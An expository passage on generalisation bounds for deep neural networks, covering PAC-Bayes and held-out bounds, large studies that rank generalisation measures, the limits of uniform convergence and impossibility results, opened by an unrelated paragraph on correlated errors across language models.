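Language models share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Members that give different wrong answers reveal a problem by disagreeing, but, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out, the failure goes unnoticed when they all give the same wrong answer.

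## What the gap between bound and test error means

A bound may be far above the test error even when the data meet every condition of the theorem. For example, one of Dziugaite and Roy's randomised MNIST networks had a bound of 16.1% and a test error of 3.4%. How much this gap matters depends on what the bound is used for.

When the aim is to certify a model, the gap makes the guarantee less useful. A hospital that can tolerate 5% error cannot use a 16% guarantee, however good the classifier is, and a held-out bound will usually serve it best. Explaining why a network generalises is a different task, and Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a validation set a post hoc measurement that provides little insight into why a learning method works.

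Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, treat every rule for predicting a network's error as a theory that experiments can test. The held-out bound is accurate, but it depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data, so it doesn't predict the error of another network. A VC bound depends on little besides the architecture and the sample size, and it wrongly predicts the effect of extra width or depth. They expect a satisfactory theory to lie between the two, less precise than the held-out bound but dependent on fewer details.

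A loose bound can still be informative. A formula that always gave ten times the true error would be a poor certificate but would rank networks perfectly. Some looseness is also unrelated to the networks themselves. For the ResNet20 ensemble, the factor-four inequality for votes accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

### What an explanation has to do

Nagarajan and Kolter list five things that a bound should do if it is to explain generalisation:

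- be small, and ideally nonvacuous;
- change with the network's width and depth as the error does;
- apply to the network that ordinary training produced, without modification;
- rise with the share of training labels that are random;
- fall as the training set grows, at the same rate as the error.

In 2019 they found no bound that did all five. The bounds that applied to the original network were very large, and most of the small ones were for networks that had been compressed, randomised or further optimised.

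A held-out bound meets all five conditions because it tracks the test error. The list therefore also needs the condition that a measure may use the trained model, the optimiser and the training data, but not a validation set. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) state this condition explicitly in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*.

A formula can track the error without identifying its cause. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, for which one valid bound grows with the length of the weight vector. Halving that vector after training would lower the formula's value but change no predictions, because they depend only on the vector's direction. The theorem would no longer apply, since it assumes a fixed scale. The data and the training rule together determine the length, so it can be a good indicator of error under ordinary training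 and a useless one after an intervention.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues ran the first large test of whether such measures track generalisation. They gave seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser) three values each and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for all 2,187 combinations. Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN, brought the total above 10,000 networks. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, so almost all the networks correctly classified over 99% of their training images and differed mainly in their generalisation gap.

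Jiang and colleagues computed 40 measures and scored each by Kendall's rank correlation with the generalisation gap. The score is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the same order as the gap does, −1 if it reverses every pair, and 0 if the two are unrelated. A measure that recorded only depth and otherwise guessed would reach 0.36. The researchers therefore also compared networks that differed in only one of seven settings, including depth, and averaged the results over the settings, which reduces the depth-only score to 0.11.

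| Measure | Overall correlation | Average over single settings |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sharpness, scaled to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap with added noise of two percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

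VC dimension has a negative score because deeper and wider networks had smaller gaps. The spectral-norm bound, which multiplies the largest stretching factors of each layer, did worse than chance for all seven settings. The best measures were based on sharpness, and depend on how far the weights can move before the training error reaches 10%. The best sharpness measure in the table has a score of 0.48, which means it orders about 74% of pairs correctly.

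This supports the idea that flat regions matter. However, the PAC-Bayes entry is a simple formula that compares the size of the weights with the noise they tolerate, not one of the optimised bounds that give nonvacuous guarantees. It also had slightly negative scores when only dropout or only width changed.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averages hide failures. They compared pairs of configurations that differed only in dataset, training set size, learning rate, width or depth. They trained ten networks for each configuration, discarded pairs whose difference in gap was within the noise, and judged each of 24 measures by its worst pair. In 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one pair for which it always got the direction of the difference in gap wrong.

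One bad pair is enough to fail this test, so the breakdown by setting is more informative. Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew, although some norm-based bounds rose for small, shallow networks. The effect of width was hard to assess because width barely changed the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons were distinguishable from noise. Some PAC-Bayes measures predicted the effect of depth in many configurations, and one of them failed almost only on CIFAR-10.

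Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that small changes in training can drastically alter a generalisation measure while hardly changing the test error. They trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST and computed the path norm, which sums the products of weights along every path through the network. With SGD and momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought it back above 100,000, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude.

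A PAC-Bayes measure was more stable, but it took nearly the same values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where test errors differ greatly.

Zhang and Louis get better results from a bound on functions instead of weights. It uses the probability p that randomly drawn weights give a network that fits the whole training set. If the prior is the random draw and the posterior is the same draw restricted to networks that fit, the KL divergence is exactly ln(1/p). For example, if p is e^(−1,000) and there are 10,000 training examples, the bound is about 9.5%, ignoring the small term for δ. This bound ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the test error as the training sets grew. It doesn't depend on the trained network or the optimiser, so it cannot explain differences between training methods, as Zhang and Louis acknowledge. They also estimate p with a Gaussian process, which approximates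 a very wide network and leaves out feature learning.

### A good classifier that two-sided bounds cannot cover

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the problem with a large family of bounds is the proof technique, uniform convergence, which limits the gap between training and test error for all models in a class at once. If they are right, finding a better measure than those above would not be enough to fix these bounds. Their simplest example is a linear classifier.

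In each input, a few signal coordinates equal 2y·u, where y is the label (+1 or −1), u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, and m is the number of training examples. The other D coordinates are Gaussian noise with a total squared length of about 32. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its weights on the signal coordinates become 2m·u, and its weights on the noise coordinates become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

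On a new input, the signal contributes 2m·u · 2y·u = 4y, which has the correct sign. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(m/D). This is negligible when D is much larger than m, so the classifier is almost always right.

On a training example, the noise contributes about 32y, because that example's own noise vector is part of the sum, and the total is 36y. If we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set, the noise contributes −32y, the total is −28y, and the same classifier gets every example wrong.

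Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set was as likely as the original. A uniform bound may ignore a fraction δ of all possible samples, but it must ignore the same ones for every classifier. Removing at least one sample from every such pair would mean ignoring about half of all samples, so for small δ, some training set and its reversal both remain. The classifier trained on that set has a measured error of 100% on the reversal but a true error of at most ε. A two-sided bound on the difference between measured and true error must therefore be at least 1 − ε, even if the class contains only classifiers that generalise well.

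Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified the whole set. This part of the argument is experimental because training a network is harder to analyse than a single gradient step.

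A held-out bound avoids this problem because it concerns one classifier fixed before the sample is drawn, and for that classifier the reversed sample is extremely unlikely. A purely one-sided bound would also avoid it, because the problem arises when the measured error is far above the true error, which is harmless for an upper limit. But Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. They show that two common ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound into a guarantee for a single network have the same problem. For one of these, their result only shows that the bound in the linear example must be at least about 22%, which is loose but still better than guessing.

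Another option is to set the noise weights to zero, which leaves a classifier with few parameters, a small test error and a nonvacuous bound. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression and added noise may work for deep networks because both suppress such irregularities. The bound covers the modified classifier, and in this example uniform convergence cannot extend it to the original. Their result leaves open whether uniform convergence works with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. They also recommend looking at stability, which measures how much the trained model changes when one example changes.

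### What no formula can do with the training set alone

Gastpar and colleagues prove a limit that does not depend on the proof technique. Suppose a network fits its training set perfectly. The rule it learned may be correct everywhere, or the labels outside the training set may follow a different rule that the architecture could represent equally well. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only those two gives the same number, which cannot be close to the true error in both.

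Consider a formula that estimates test error without using the learning method or the data distribution. If the VC dimension of the class is at least twice the number of examples, the estimate is off by about 12.5 percentage points or more for at least 49% of the combinations of method and distribution. Knowing the learning method helps only partly. If the method learns certain parity functions well (functions that indicate whether the number of ones among some chosen input bits is odd or even), no formula can estimate its error to within 25 percentage points on every distribution.

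The theorems of Gastpar and colleagues rule out a bound that is tight for all distributions at once, although a loose bound can still be valid. An explanation of why networks work on photographs need not cover all distributions, but it must include an assumption about photographs or about training. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior supplies this assumption, and the bound is tight only if the prior happens to favour networks that fit the data. Gastpar and colleagues recommend bounds for specific combinations of learning methods and distributions, while acknowledging that others may interpret their theorems differently.

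### Bounds on the region that training visits

A bound can account for the training method by covering only the weights that the optimiser passes through. That set depends on the training data, so an ordinary union bound doesn't apply, and researchers have extended PAC-Bayes theory to random sets of models. They measure the set's complexity by its geometry, such as the fractal dimension of the optimiser's path or how its points cluster at different distances. A path that keeps returning to a small region counts as simple even if the network has millions of weights.

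These bounds compare each path only with the sample that produced it, so the reversed sample above is not directly an obstacle. However, they include an additional term for how strongly the path depends on the data. This dependence is strong in the linear example because the noise weights are a sum of training examples. The term is also difficult to calculate for real networks, and some newer results instead assume that training is stable. That makes the bound easier to interpret, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption.

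Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, look at the network that training returns instead of the path. Apart from constants and simplifications, their bound on the gap for a fully connected network is

√( (1/n) · sum over layers of (units in + units out) · d )

where d is the effective dimension of the layer's inputs, roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably across the training set. In a layer with 1,000 units on each side whose inputs use only ten directions, the product is 20,000, compared with a million weights. The bound was orders of magnitude smaller than norm-based bounds in their experiments, and it fell as the networks grew, as the error usually does.

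The bound is of little use as a certificate. With 50,000 examples, that one layer already adds 63 percentage points before any constants are included. Computing the bound from the training sample alone also requires a condition on the learned features that Li and Xu leave as an open problem. Its value is in identifying feature compression as a property that changes in the right direction with network size.

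### Do existing bounds already explain deep learning?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the theory needed to explain generalisation has existed for decades. Three phenomena supposedly contradict this theory: networks can fit random labels yet generalise when trained on real ones (benign overfitting), they work well with more parameters than training examples, and their test error can fall, rise and then fall again as they grow (double descent).

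Wilson reproduces them with simpler models. One is a degree-150 polynomial trained with a penalty on its coefficients that increases with the power. It can fit pure noise, but the penalty keeps the high-power coefficients small unless the data require them, so it fits simple data with a simple curve. Wilson calls this preference for some members of a flexible class a soft inductive bias. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise the flexibility of the class, whereas PAC-Bayes and code-length bounds penalise only the complexity of the chosen model and, as the compression experiments showed, become looser when the labels are random.

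The numbers support this less strongly than Wilson suggests. Wilson's example of a surprisingly tight bound is 16.6% on CIFAR-10, from Lotfi and colleagues, a group that includes Wilson. That bound uses a prior learned from part of the data, and the group had argued that such bounds explain little because the prior alone does about as well. Their bound with a data-independent prior is 58.2%.

Zhang and Louis also object that even the data-independent compression bounds describe the wrong network. As the training set grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, whereas ordinary networks reach almost zero training error. Most of the bound therefore came from errors introduced by compression. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the KL term hardly changed with the size of the training set, so they argue that it doesn't capture how the difficulty of learning changes with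 more data.

The set-up may partly explain that last result. Zhang and Louis appear to have kept the dimension of the random subspace fixed along each curve, which largely fixes the size of the compressed file. Lotfi and colleagues instead search for the dimension that gives the best bound, which could change with the amount of data. The objection about training error is harder to answer. Bounds found by direct optimisation, such as Dziugaite and Roy's, have a similar weakness, since the randomised network they apply to made about twice as many errors as the ordinary one.

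Wilson's argument shows that good generalisation by a very flexible model contradicts no theorem. A network that fits its data and has a short description must generalise, however large its class. The argument does not settle why training finds networks with short descriptions, or why larger networks seem to compress better, which Wilson calls a fascinating open question. Wilson tentatively suggests that flat, simple solutions take up a growing share of weight space as networks grow, so that almost any search would find them. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until the training loss was low and got networks that generalised competitively with ordinarily trained ones. On this view, the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions can help but is not necessary. Li and Xu found that SGD with momentum steers networks towards a low effective dimension, which is consistent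 with the optimiser helping but does not test whether its help is necessary.
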